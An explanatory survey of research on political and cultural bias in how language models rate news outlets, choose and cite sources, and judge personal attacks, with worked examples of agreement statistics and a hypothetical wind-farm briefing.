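# Bias and cultural variation in how AI judges reliable sources, personal attacks and constructive feedback

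## The judgements an AI agent makes, and what bias in them means

An AI agent is a language model that searches, selects, summarises or moderates text on someone's behalf. Google and Microsoft, for example, have added such models to their search engines to answer questions from web pages. An agent has to judge which sources are more reliable and which remarks are ruder. Researchers who study bias in these judgements usually compare them with human ones, which is difficult mainly because humans also disagree.

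### A wind farm and 200 comments

Suppose the council of a coastal town asks an agent for a briefing on a proposed wind farm that has divided residents. The agent searches and finds a noise study by the national energy agency, some articles in the regional newspaper, and a blog by a man who has logged sound levels near turbines in the next valley. It cites the study and the articles but leaves out the blog.

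Real models show the same preference. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of contradictory claims about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. Most of the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, although repeating a claim from a less favoured source could reverse this preference. The agency may well deserve more trust than the blogger, but the measurements alone don't settle how much weight an official role should carry against two years of meter readings in a field.

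Next the agent condenses 200 residents' comments into one page. Suppose 110 people favour the project, 84 oppose it because of the view, and six, all from the same lane, worry about their wells. A summary that gave each group space in proportion to its size would give those six about 3% of the page, a line at most, while one based on what people stand to lose might open with them. The agent can't decide between these summaries by counting the comments more carefully.

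A resident replies to a comment, "You clearly haven't read the plan, so stop wasting our time." The agent hides the reply as a personal attack, meaning an insulting, belittling or threatening remark aimed at a person, rather than criticism of what the person said or did. Some readers would agree that the reply is belittling. Others would see it as a blunt but fair complaint about someone who hadn't read the plan.

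Finally, a woman drafts a comment saying that the council lied about an earlier road scheme. The agent advises her to write instead that she has "concerns about past communication". This is good advice if a constructive comment is meant to keep the other side talking, but not if it is meant to identify what went wrong, because the new wording leaves out her claim that the council lied.

Even if the agent gets every fact in this briefing right, people could still object to each step, because each step depends on a standard of trust, fair coverage, civility or helpfulness that somebody has to choose.

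### Three meanings of bias

People who object to the briefing would probably all call it biased, but they could mean quite different things. *Only a Little to the Left*, a study of political leanings in eleven models, criticises earlier work on political bias for not clearly defining the term.

Philosophers have offered general definitions of bias. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, discuss a proposal by Danks and London that bias is deviation from a standard. They find it too broad, because every crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, but people don't call a burglary biased. They prefer an account by Kelly, on which bias breaks a symmetry that matters in the context, as when a coin lands on one side more often than the other. A bias in this sense need not be bad. For example, an agent should trust a measuring station more than a rumour, even though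 this means treating the two sources unequally.

It helps to separate three things in judgements about sources and comments. One is systematic error against a standard that everyone involved accepts. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news outlets and compared their verdicts with reliability ratings from expert organisations such as NewsGuard. The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. But GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable ones unreliable, so it erred mostly towards distrust. Anyone who accepts NewsGuard's ratings can call that a bias without making a political judgement.

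Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the same experiment, all three models wrongly classed reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable substantially more often than reliable outlets of the centre or left. An overall error rate would not show this difference. Similarly, the agent in the wind farm case might wrongly hide very few replies, but most of those could be from the fishing families at the harbour.

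People who never accepted an agent's standard have grounds to call the agent biased, even if it matches that standard perfectly for every group. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) describes how this can happen when the guidelines that tell people how to label examples for a model rest on one political culture. In its example, hate speech in Arabic, annotators disagreed systematically when they applied label definitions made for one cultural context to text in several dialects.

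Waters and Honenberger's classification covers error and unequal treatment. Its remaining class is for reasoning that departs from an ideal procedure, such as the rules of probability, so it doesn't quite capture a dispute over whose standard to use. That dispute needs its own category because the usual remedy for error, training a model to match the developer's standard more closely, doesn't help people who reject that standard and may make things worse for them.

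### Whose judgement counts as the right answer

To score a model, researchers need a reference standard, which is the human judgement they compare with the model's. One kind is expert ratings, made by people who apply published criteria. A small organisation's ratings can in effect set the right answer for thousands of outlets.

For comments, the usual standard is the label chosen by a majority of raters, who mark each comment as, for instance, hateful or acceptable. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined 20,148 posts, each labelled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two raters choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the standard procedure records "hate speech" and drops the third vote. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts set aside for training. A model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the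 posts where raters had agreed and on only 58% of the others. Researchers long treated such disagreements as noise, but *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes a growing body of work that treats them as information about how people differ.

A researcher can also take one group's view as the standard, such as that of Republicans or of the harbour families. Or a community can write down its rules, which makes them easier to inspect, but people still have to apply them. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) reports how annotators used a guideline to judge sentences from reviews of scientific papers for toxicity, a broad label for rude or disrespectful comments. One reviewer had asked whether a better method would be to "just" take some information directly. An annotator flagged "just" as belittling, and the annotators had to discuss it.

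The same decision by the agent to hide the reply about the unread plan could be correct under a forum rule against telling people to stop talking, and wrong if judged by a two-to-one vote of local raters.

### The measures, in small numbers

Rank correlation measures how far two people, or a person and a model, put things in the same order. Suppose experts, the agent and opponents of the wind farm each rank five outlets from most reliable (1) to least (5):

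| Outlet | Experts | Agent | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public broadcaster | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Regional newspaper | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Energy trade magazine | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Village newsletter | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Campaign blog | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The common version, Spearman's ρ (rho), is calculated by squaring the gap between each outlet's two ranks and adding up the squares to get a total D. With n outlets and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)). Between the agent and the experts, D is 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Between the agent and the opponents, D is 32, so ρ = −0.6. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and values near 0 mean little relation. Because ρ depends only on rank order, an agent that gave every outlet half the experts' score would still get a 1.

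*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) reports real data similar to this table. The model Llama 3.3 rated the credibility of 27 American outlets, and its ratings correlated at 0.81 with those of experts, 0.36 with those of Democrats and −0.24 with those of Republicans. One could describe the model as a good judge of news or as one that leans against Republicans. The experts' ratings also correlated negatively with those of Republicans, at −0.47 (not statistically significant with so few outlets), so a model that copied the experts exactly would have disagreed with Republicans too.

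Agreement among models does not show that they are right either. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) compared nine models and found that their ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another on average, but only at 0.50 with experts' ratings.

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that a model wrongly flags. Suppose raters call 180 of the 200 comments acceptable and the other 20 personal attacks. The agent flags 18 of the attacks and nine acceptable comments, so its false-positive rate is 9 out of 180, or 5%. The share of its flags that were wrong is a different figure, 9 out of 27. If the harbour families wrote 30 of the acceptable comments and six of the nine that were wrongly flagged, the false-positive rate is 20% for them and 2% for everybody else.

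If people from the harbour replaced the raters, they might find ten of the supposed attacks acceptable. The agent would then have wrongly flagged 19 of 190 acceptable comments if it had flagged all ten. Its false-positive rate would have doubled to 10%, even though its decisions were the same.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. One calls six abnormal and the other calls nine abnormal. They agree on six abnormal traces and eleven normal ones, which is 85% of the total. If each had sorted at random but kept their own share of abnormal calls, they would still have agreed about 52% of the time (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by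 the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

The correction matters most when one label is rare, as personal attacks often are. If two raters each flag five comments out of 100 and never flag the same one, they agree on 90% of the comments, because both let those 90 pass. Yet they have no shared idea of what an attack is, and their kappa is slightly below zero. Two raters with the same background can also reach a high kappa by applying a standard that other people reject.

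### How a standard gets into a model

A model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous collection of documents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the collections behind three openly documented model families. Most documents had no political leaning. Among those that did, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the documents correlated at 0.88 with the stances the models expressed. This correlation is strong, but it covers few issues and can't prove that the text caused the models' stances. Two annotators labelled a sample of documents as the reference standard for checking the study's automatic classifier, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection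 to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy.

Human feedback comes next. People rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers that score well, so it matters who the raters are. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who all rated answers from the same pool. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Models tuned on women's ratings then did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models tuned on men's. When the researchers combined ratings, keeping every rating, including disagreements, cut toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote.

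The operator, the company or public body that deploys the model, can add instructions that the user never sees. Yang and Menczer used such instructions to give models a Democratic or Republican identity, and the models' credibility ratings shifted towards outlets on that side. Operators also use instructions to try to remove a slant. Anthropic places a text on even-handedness before every conversation on its claude.ai website, but not before requests that programmers send directly to the model. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares the two set-ups for Claude Opus 4.7 on opposed political requests. With the text in place, the model's tone became more consistent between the two sides (from 39.3% to 50.8%) but its helpfulness became less consistent (from 64.3% to 52.4%), leaving the average almost unchanged.

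The last influence is the user's own prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models keep their position on 24 political issues when the prompt changes. A Mistral model changed its position on 19 of them, while Grok-3-mini mostly kept its positions. Language may be part of the reason, because a model probably draws more on Greek documents when asked about the Aegean islands in Greek, and more on Turkish documents when asked the same question in Turkish. What users reveal about themselves can also affect the answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models leaned less liberal when the prompt identified the user as a conservative.

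## How models rate the reliability of news outlets

The simplest way to study how a model judges sources is to name a news outlet and ask it for a score. Yang and Menczer did this with nine models and 7,523 websites. They gave each model only the site's address and asked for a credibility rating between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model did not know the site. GPT-4o rated reuters.com 1.0, explaining that Reuters was a well-established organisation with a long history of reliable news. The other eight models rated it above 0.9 for similar reasons.

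The models gave Reuters this score without reading any of its articles. Yang and Menczer suggest that models condense the descriptions of an outlet in their training text, which would make the score a summary of the outlet's reputation. Reputation is often a decent guide to accuracy, but it depends on who has written about an outlet, and few people write about small outlets such as village newsletters.

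### How NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate outlets

Researchers mostly check models' scores against expert ratings, so what the experts measure matters. NewsGuard employs journalists to rate websites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, sets out nine tests, and a site gets either all the points for a test or none.

| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| Publishes no significant amount of false or badly misleading content | 22 |
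| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard considers a site with 60 points or more credible, at least with exceptions, and a site with fewer than 60 unreliable. Its analysts ask publishers for comment before publishing a failing grade, and they don't mark a site down for the opinions it expresses.

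Several of these tests concern how a newsroom works rather than whether its stories are true. Suppose a man blogs his measurements of turbine noise and has never published a false reading. But his blog is anonymous, doesn't say who pays for it, mixes readings with complaints about the council, and has never printed a correction, when NewsGuard looks for at least one a year. It would score 57.5 out of 100 and be rated unreliable. A site that failed only the two tests worth the most points would score 60 and be rated credible with exceptions, though a site that published many falsehoods would probably fail other tests too.

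Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a website that rates outlets' factual reporting from very low to very high and places them on a separate political scale from left to right. It also rates their credibility as high, medium or low. According to Loru and colleagues, the credibility rating combines factual accuracy, bias, and traffic or longevity, so an outlet's political slant affects its credibility rating. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) used MBFC's factuality labels for 4,192 outlets, of which 2,395 were high, 1,200 mixed and 597 low.

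### Refusals, mistakes and agreement

Yang and Menczer's audit tested nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each company's larger models declined to rate sites more often than its smaller ones, mainly when the site was little known. Only 3,077 sites, or 41%, got a rating from all nine models.

Smaller models declined less often but made more mistakes. The researchers read the answers for 200 randomly chosen sites and counted the plainly wrong ones. Sometimes a model rated a site it had failed to identify or mixed up two organisations, so a refusal can be the better answer for little-known sites. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org.

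The models agreed with one another (0.79) much more than with the experts (0.50 on average, ranging from 0.45 to 0.55 across models). A rank correlation of 0.50 means that a model and the experts will put two randomly chosen outlets in the same order about two times out of three, compared with one time out of two by chance.

Shared training text probably explains why the models agree so closely. They also all came from American companies. *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) compared Chinese and Western models on the quality of individual news articles and found consistent differences. The Chinese models tended to emphasise new information and description, while the Western ones gave higher scores for fluency and presentation. An audit that included Chinese models might also find less agreement about outlets.

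### Stated criteria or learned associations

When models explain a rating, they tend to mention criteria such as transparency and factual reporting. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these criteria produce the ratings. It is the final version of the homepage study described earlier and now covers six models and 2,286 outlets.

In one test, the models received only an outlet's web address, without the text of its homepage. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1-score fell from 0.86 with the homepage text to 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and falls when a model misses outlets that belong in a class or includes outlets that don't.) So the homepage text added little, and the models seem to have based most of each judgement on what they already associated with the address.

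In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) did the reverse, keeping the article the same and changing the outlet's name. They showed models that can read images screenshots of six neutral news articles under the mastheads of eight outlets, and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. Counting only the answers "yes" and "no", Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave "yes" a probability of 99.8% under the masthead of *The New York Times* and 1% under the *National Enquirer*'s. Its ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's, although with so few outlets the true figure could be much lower. The model ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, while MBFC ranks the *Mirror* higher.

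The question was about the source, so the masthead should have some influence on the answer. More worrying is a second test, in which the articles gave the same facts either with good sourcing or with warning signs of poor journalism. The model still rated a source as credible when an article full of warning signs appeared under a reputable masthead, and by the researchers' index the masthead mattered about 1.8 times as much as the content.

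Agents that can open web pages may still rely on memory when they rate news outlets. In the earlier version of their study, Loru and colleagues gave agents tools for reading pages and searching the web, and told them not to use prior knowledge. The Gemini agent looked at specific articles for 21% of the 71 outlets, and the GPT agent did so for 33%. For the rest, they used at most the homepage or a search.

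In the final version, fifty people without special expertise and agents running on Gemini followed the same fixed procedure, choosing and ranking five of six criteria before rating Italian outlets. Both put factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked transparent ownership among their top three, while people often put it last and gave more weight to manipulative language and the quality of the writing. The agents rejected 77% of the outlets that people had called reliable. The people's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's, so this disagreement doesn't necessarily count against the agents.

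Loru and colleagues conclude that models replace human reasoning with statistical association. The address-only test supports the claim about association. The evidence that people reason differently is weaker, because the researchers recorded which criteria people chose and what verdicts they gave. Those records show little about how people reasoned, and experts may rely on reputation too.

### Which reliable outlets the models reject

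In the final version, as in the earlier one, the models were good at spotting unreliable outlets and worse at recognising reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates as reliable unreliable. One reason may be that a homepage rarely shows a newsroom's record of corrections. The models also had to answer "reliable" or "unreliable", with no middle option, and Llama 4 Maverick answered "unreliable" for 77% of the outlets that MBFC rates as medium credibility.

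These errors varied with the outlets' political orientation. To compare groups of equal size, Loru and colleagues randomly drew 40 outlets from each combination of political orientation and NewsGuard verdict, calculated the share of errors, and repeated this 10,000 times. As in the earlier version, every model wrongly rejected right-leaning outlets most often.

The researchers don't interpret this as partisan preference. They point out that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training text, so a model may mistake ordinary conservative journalism for such material because they share vocabulary. In the models' explanations, right-leaning terms did cluster around outlets the models had called unreliable.

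This could happen even if the association were accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 right-leaning outlets and 20 of 100 left-leaning outlets are unreliable. A model that judges only by leaning is most accurate if it rates every right-leaning outlet unreliable and every left-leaning outlet reliable, which gives it 140 correct answers out of 200. But it then rejects all 40 reliable right-leaning outlets and none of the reliable left-leaning ones, which is unfair to those 40 even though the two groups' averages really differ.

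Some newer models make this kind of mistake more than others. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested whether models wrongly call genuine entertainment stories fake more often than genuine hard news. GPT-5.2 made this error 8.8 percentage points more often on entertainment stories and DeepSeek-V3.2 10.1 points more often, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. The test used single articles and did not involve party politics, but it suggests that we can't assume the political errors of 2024 models have either persisted or disappeared in current ones.

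### Giving the model a party

Yang and Menczer also had a measure of political leaning for 2,683 of their sites, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared the site on Twitter. They subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's, and compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. This accounts for the higher expert ratings that left-leaning sites in the data tend to have. Seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning sites.

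The researchers then added one line to the instructions, telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. As a Republican, every model favoured right-leaning sites. As a Democrat, every model except o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones. The Independent identity removed any significant lean in five models and left a weaker liberal lean in the other four. It also brought all nine models' ratings closer to the experts' than having no identity did. Averaging a model's Democratic and Republican ratings usually worked better than using either alone, but was not much better than using the Independent identity.

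The effect of the identities is clear, because the same model rated the same sites each time. The lean without an identity is less certain. The experts already rate left-leaning sites higher, so a model that only exaggerated their distinctions, scoring good sites higher and bad sites lower than they did, would also seem to favour the left.

### The United States, Germany and Bangladesh

Wenzel Neves and colleagues also included the public's views. They sent 22,560 prompts about 27 American and 20 German outlets to Llama 3.3, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-oss-120b, in English and German and in two phrasings. Language and phrasing made little difference. The models' credibility ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.80 to 0.84 for American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for German ones. These correlations are much higher than the 0.50 in the larger audit, perhaps because the outlets were well known enough to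 appear in public surveys.

The table shows how closely some of the public's ratings followed those of the experts and the models.

| Group | Correlation with experts | Correlation with the three models |
|---|---|---|
| US Democrats | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| US Independents | 0.77 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| US Republicans | −0.47 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| German liberal left | 0.83 | 0.45 to 0.78 |
| German conservative right | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.51 |
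| Germans who agree with mainstream media | 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.78 |
| Germans who reject mainstream media | −0.08 | 0.17 to 0.43 |

In the United States, the split follows party lines. Americans of both parties largely agree with the models about which outlets lean left or right (correlations of 0.67 to 0.76), but they disagree about which ones to trust. In Germany, all the correlations with the models are positive. Llama's ratings were slightly closer to those of the liberal right (0.57) than to those of the liberal left (0.45), though neither figure is statistically significant. MBFC's ratings of German outlets differ most from those of people who reject mainstream media altogether.

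The American figures look inconsistent. Llama's ratings correlated at 0.81 with the experts', and the experts' at 0.77 with those of Independents. Together, these figures require a correlation of at least about 0.25 between Llama and Independents, but the reported figure is −0.05. The likely explanation is that the researchers adapted each prompt to the scale of the survey being compared. Llama would then have produced one set of ratings for factual reporting, to compare with the experts', and another for trustworthiness, to compare with the public's. The two sets evidently ranked the outlets differently.

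*Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) applied Yang and Menczer's method to the 20 most popular outlets in Bangladesh. The experts were 32 people from journalism and media studies, mostly under 30. The results were similar to those of the American audit. The nine models agreed more with one another (average correlation 0.72) than with the experts (0.45). Six models rated outlets they associated with the Awami League, which governed until August 2024, as more credible than outlets they associated with its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party.

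The experts had called 19 of the 20 outlets independent, so the comparison between parties relies on the models' own labels. Those labels differed from the experts' for between 10% and 80% of the outlets, depending on the model. The study therefore gives better evidence that models mislabel the political position of Bangladeshi newspapers than that they favour one party's press.

### Biased, or right?

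Models rank American outlets much as experts do, and experts rank them much as Democrats and Independents do but quite differently from Republicans. This suggests that models' rankings tend to be closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. These correlations alone don't show whether the models are politically biased or right. That depends on whether the experts' ratings are slanted or accurate.

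Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent left-wing lean may simply reflect how closely their ratings match those of experts, but that can't be the whole explanation. The models they tested ranked outlets differently when asked about trust. Loru and colleagues, who treated NewsGuard's ratings as correct, also found that models were more likely to wrongly reject reliable outlets if they leaned right. Even people who fully accept the expert ratings should therefore object to some of what the models do.

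The best evidence that expert ratings are reliable is that experts agree with one another. Yang and Menczer used ratings that combine six lists, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's, and an earlier comparison had found these lists highly consistent. Ratings by the public offer some support as well. Yang and Menczer cite an experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which people rated news sources in line with their own politics, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with those of experts. In the data from Wenzel Neves and colleagues, the ratings of the American public as a whole matched the experts' at 0.70. If averaging cancels out partisan errors, the combined ratings may reflect real quality.

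Neither point is conclusive. Raters with similar training and methods can make the same mistakes, just as models with similar training text can. Errors cancel only if both sides make them to the same degree. If Democrats trust some outlets a lot and others hardly at all, while Republicans distrust most of them about equally, the average ratings will rank the outlets in the Democrats' order.

Experts arguably have a slant of their own, partly because they leave so much to judgement. In NewsGuard's most heavily weighted test, analysts decide what level of falsehood shows clear disregard for accuracy. Tests on corrections and named staff also suit established newsrooms. InfluenceWatch notes that conservative critics accuse NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers, and that NewsGuard denies this. MBFC counts political bias directly in its credibility rating. But none of this shows that the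 ratings are wrong about any given outlet, and NewsGuard's most heavily weighted tests do concern accuracy.

Models may also agree with experts because they have memorised the ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched their models' explanations and found that GPT-oss mentioned MBFC 88 times, Llama three times and Mixtral never. They conclude that two of the three models had seen the expert ratings in training. NewsGuard also advertises that leading AI companies use its data. If so, a correlation of 0.8 partly reflects memorisation.

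Yang and Menczer found no clear sign that models do better on popular sites, as they should if they had mostly memorised the ratings of famous outlets. This is only mild evidence against memorisation, because the lists also cover obscure sites, whose ratings models could have memorised too. A cleaner test would use outlets that experts first rated after a model's training had ended. A memorised rating may still be correct, but it can't be used to defend the experts because it isn't independent of their ratings.

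Correlations with expert or voter ratings can't show whether the models' ratings are accurate. Testing that would require assessing the articles themselves, for instance by having fact-checkers from both parties check a random sample from each outlet without knowing where the articles appeared. On current evidence, the rating gap between left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets probably reflects some real difference in reliability, which some models probably exaggerate.

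### Wikipedia's list, and other languages' lists

Editors of the English Wikipedia keep their own reliability ratings in the perennial sources list, which records the outcomes of public discussions about sources that come up repeatedly. The list sorts these sources into five categories: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated (editors should normally not cite them) and blacklisted. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) counted 184 generally reliable domains in March 2023 and 872 in the three lowest categories. Low ratings outnumber high ones partly because editors have little reason to keep discussing a source that nobody disputes.

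Wikipedia's perennial sources list works quite differently from a score out of 100. An archived 2022 copy, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, instructs editors to treat the linked discussions as more authoritative than the category, and stresses that context matters. An outlet's rating can also vary by subject. Fox News, for example, has one rating for politics and another for most other topics. Editors don't enforce the list strictly either. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that sources listed as generally reliable make up 12.7% of English Wikipedia's citations, and those listed as generally unreliable make up 2.9%. An agent that took only the category from the list would lose the reasons and exceptions that the editors consider most important.

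Other language editions of Wikipedia have lists too, so different communities' verdicts can be compared. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) compared four lists. The English list had 1,156 domains, the Chinese 211, the Russian 60 and the Swedish 51. About 37 of the Chinese domains, nine of the Russian and 28 of the Swedish were also on the English list, so the Chinese and Russian editors had mostly been discussing different sources from those on the English list.

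Citations differ more sharply. English editors have blacklisted the Russian online newspaper lenta.ru, yet Russian and Armenian articles cite it often. Chinese articles often cite huanqiu.com, a tabloid that supports the Chinese Communist Party and that English editors also reject. Baigutanova and colleagues think such outlets probably provide information and values specific to a culture or regime.

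Frequent citation doesn't prove that local editors consider an outlet reliable. They may lack alternatives on local subjects, or they may not have checked. Some articles are also translations that keep the original references. In the Uzbek edition, translations account for 73% of the pages that cite a source from the two lowest English categories. Even the *Daily Mail*, which English editors deprecated after an intense debate, appears in 181 language editions.

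Baigutanova and colleagues report that sources English editors had deprecated or blacklisted were more often missing from the local list, or discussed by Russian or Chinese editors without consensus, than approved by another edition. An agent that applied the English list to a question asked in Russian would therefore often be enforcing a decision that Russian-speaking editors had never made.

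## How agents choose which sources to use and cite

A model that gives an outlet a high rating when asked won't necessarily use that outlet's articles when it answers a question. Schuster and colleagues compared the stated and actual preferences of 13 models across 15 contrasts between sources, such as newspapers against private individuals. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model stated the same preference it acted on, but more strongly. In 38 cases, it acted on the opposite of its stated preference. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, also found that the match between stated and actual preferences varies widely, and they recommend testing models under conditions close to real use.

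### From query to citation

Suppose someone asks an agent whether wind turbines disturb sleep. The agent turns the question into one or more search queries and retrieves pages that seem relevant. It reads each page, or at least its title, web address and an excerpt. If nothing looks suitable, it may search again. It then selects material to use, writes an answer and cites some of the pages.

The source's name has little effect on basic retrieval programs, which score how well a text matches a query. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested six of these programs on news articles and found that removing or swapping the outlets' names changed the results only slightly. But commercial search engines also rank pages by their reputation and by the links that point to them, so an unknown blog may never reach the model. AI search engines seem to follow these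 rankings to some extent. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found that when an AI engine shared a site with Bing or Google for the same query, the site's most common position in the traditional engine's results was first (23% of cases in Bing and 15% in Google).

A search can also return mostly unreliable material. Lawfare describes how false stories spread in "data voids", subjects with little reliable coverage. Once fringe sites have repeated a story often enough, an agent that searches for it may find little else, however carefully it chooses among the results.

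Citations also don't fully record what shaped an answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis that found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine factual claims in the AI summaries Google shows above its search results.

Researchers test the effect of a source's name by changing only the name, as Liao and Cao did with mastheads. If the model's choice changes too, the model has a source preference, meaning it tends to favour material because of the source named on it.

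### Whose facts a model accepts

Schuster and colleagues tested the reading step on its own. They gave models two tables about an invented person, building or company, identical except for one fact, such as a date of birth, and asked which value was right. They first measured the probability the model gave each answer when the tables had no sources, then named a source for each table and measured the change. For example, a model might give one date a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when that date is attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user. Its preference for the registry would then be 10 percentage points. Because the subjects and sources are invented, the model can't rely on anything it learned about them in training.

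These prompts don't give enough information to tell which fact is true, so "can't be answered" would often be the best reply. When the researchers added that option, most models gave it a low probability, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the types of source in the same order, with government first.

As mentioned earlier, repeating a claim could reverse this ranking. When two social media users gave the same fact in separate tables, contradicting one government agency, the models' preference shifted by 34 points on average. This might be sensible, since two sources can be better than one. But the shift was almost as large, at 30 points, when one user's table simply appeared twice, and only 6 points when both users' names stood above a single table. The models were evidently reacting to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. This makes them easy to mislead on the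 web, where sites copy one another.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept most of the model's preferences between sources.

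An author's nationality can change how a model judges an opinion. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* summarises a 2025 experiment on this by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich. They had four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, write statements on 24 controversial topics and then judge them all. The prompt either named no author or attributed the statement to a person of a certain nationality or to another model. The models made 192,000 judgements in total.

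When the prompt named no author, the four models' judgements matched more than 90% of the time. When it attributed a text to "a person from China", all four models agreed with the text much less, including the one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75%. Most models also agreed slightly less with a text when told that another AI had written it.

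Germani and Spitale measured agreement with an opinion, not the decision to cite it. But the nationality bias they found is harder to defend than a preference for government records. A civil registry usually has accurate birth dates, whereas an author's nationality is not evidence of whether an argument is sound.

### Which article an agent picks

Invented sources can't show how models treat real newspapers, so Khan and colleagues used AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. They gave 12 models the three articles for each of 3,855 events and asked them to choose one. They ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown and swapped. In the swapped version, a right-leaning article might appear under the name of a left-leaning outlet.

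Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the models largely followed the names, and right-leaning articles did well under a left-leaning or centrist one. But right-leaning articles were at some disadvantage even without names. Smaller models chose more evenly, perhaps because they have learned less about each outlet.

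Dai and colleagues also used AllSides, but they measured which articles a model cited in a written answer. They prepared 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and ran each question with the articles in both orders. Their citation preference index compares the number of citations to left-leaning articles (L) with the number to right-leaning ones (R):

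index = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100%

A model that cites left-leaning articles 110 times and right-leaning ones 90 times scores 10%, which is the difference of 20 divided by the total of 200. The five models scored between 5.0% and 10.6%, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. Even the model with the strongest lean gave left-leaning articles only about 55 of every 100 citations. All five models favored left-leaning articles, though a reader would hardly notice this in a single answer.

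The researchers then separated the effect of the name from that of the text. If a model scores 8% with the names shown, 2% with them hidden and −4% with them swapped, the name moves the score 6 points up or down and the text accounts for the other 2. The real models showed a similar pattern. Hiding the names removed most of the lean but left a slight preference for left-leaning articles, and swapping the names moved the score by about the same amount again.

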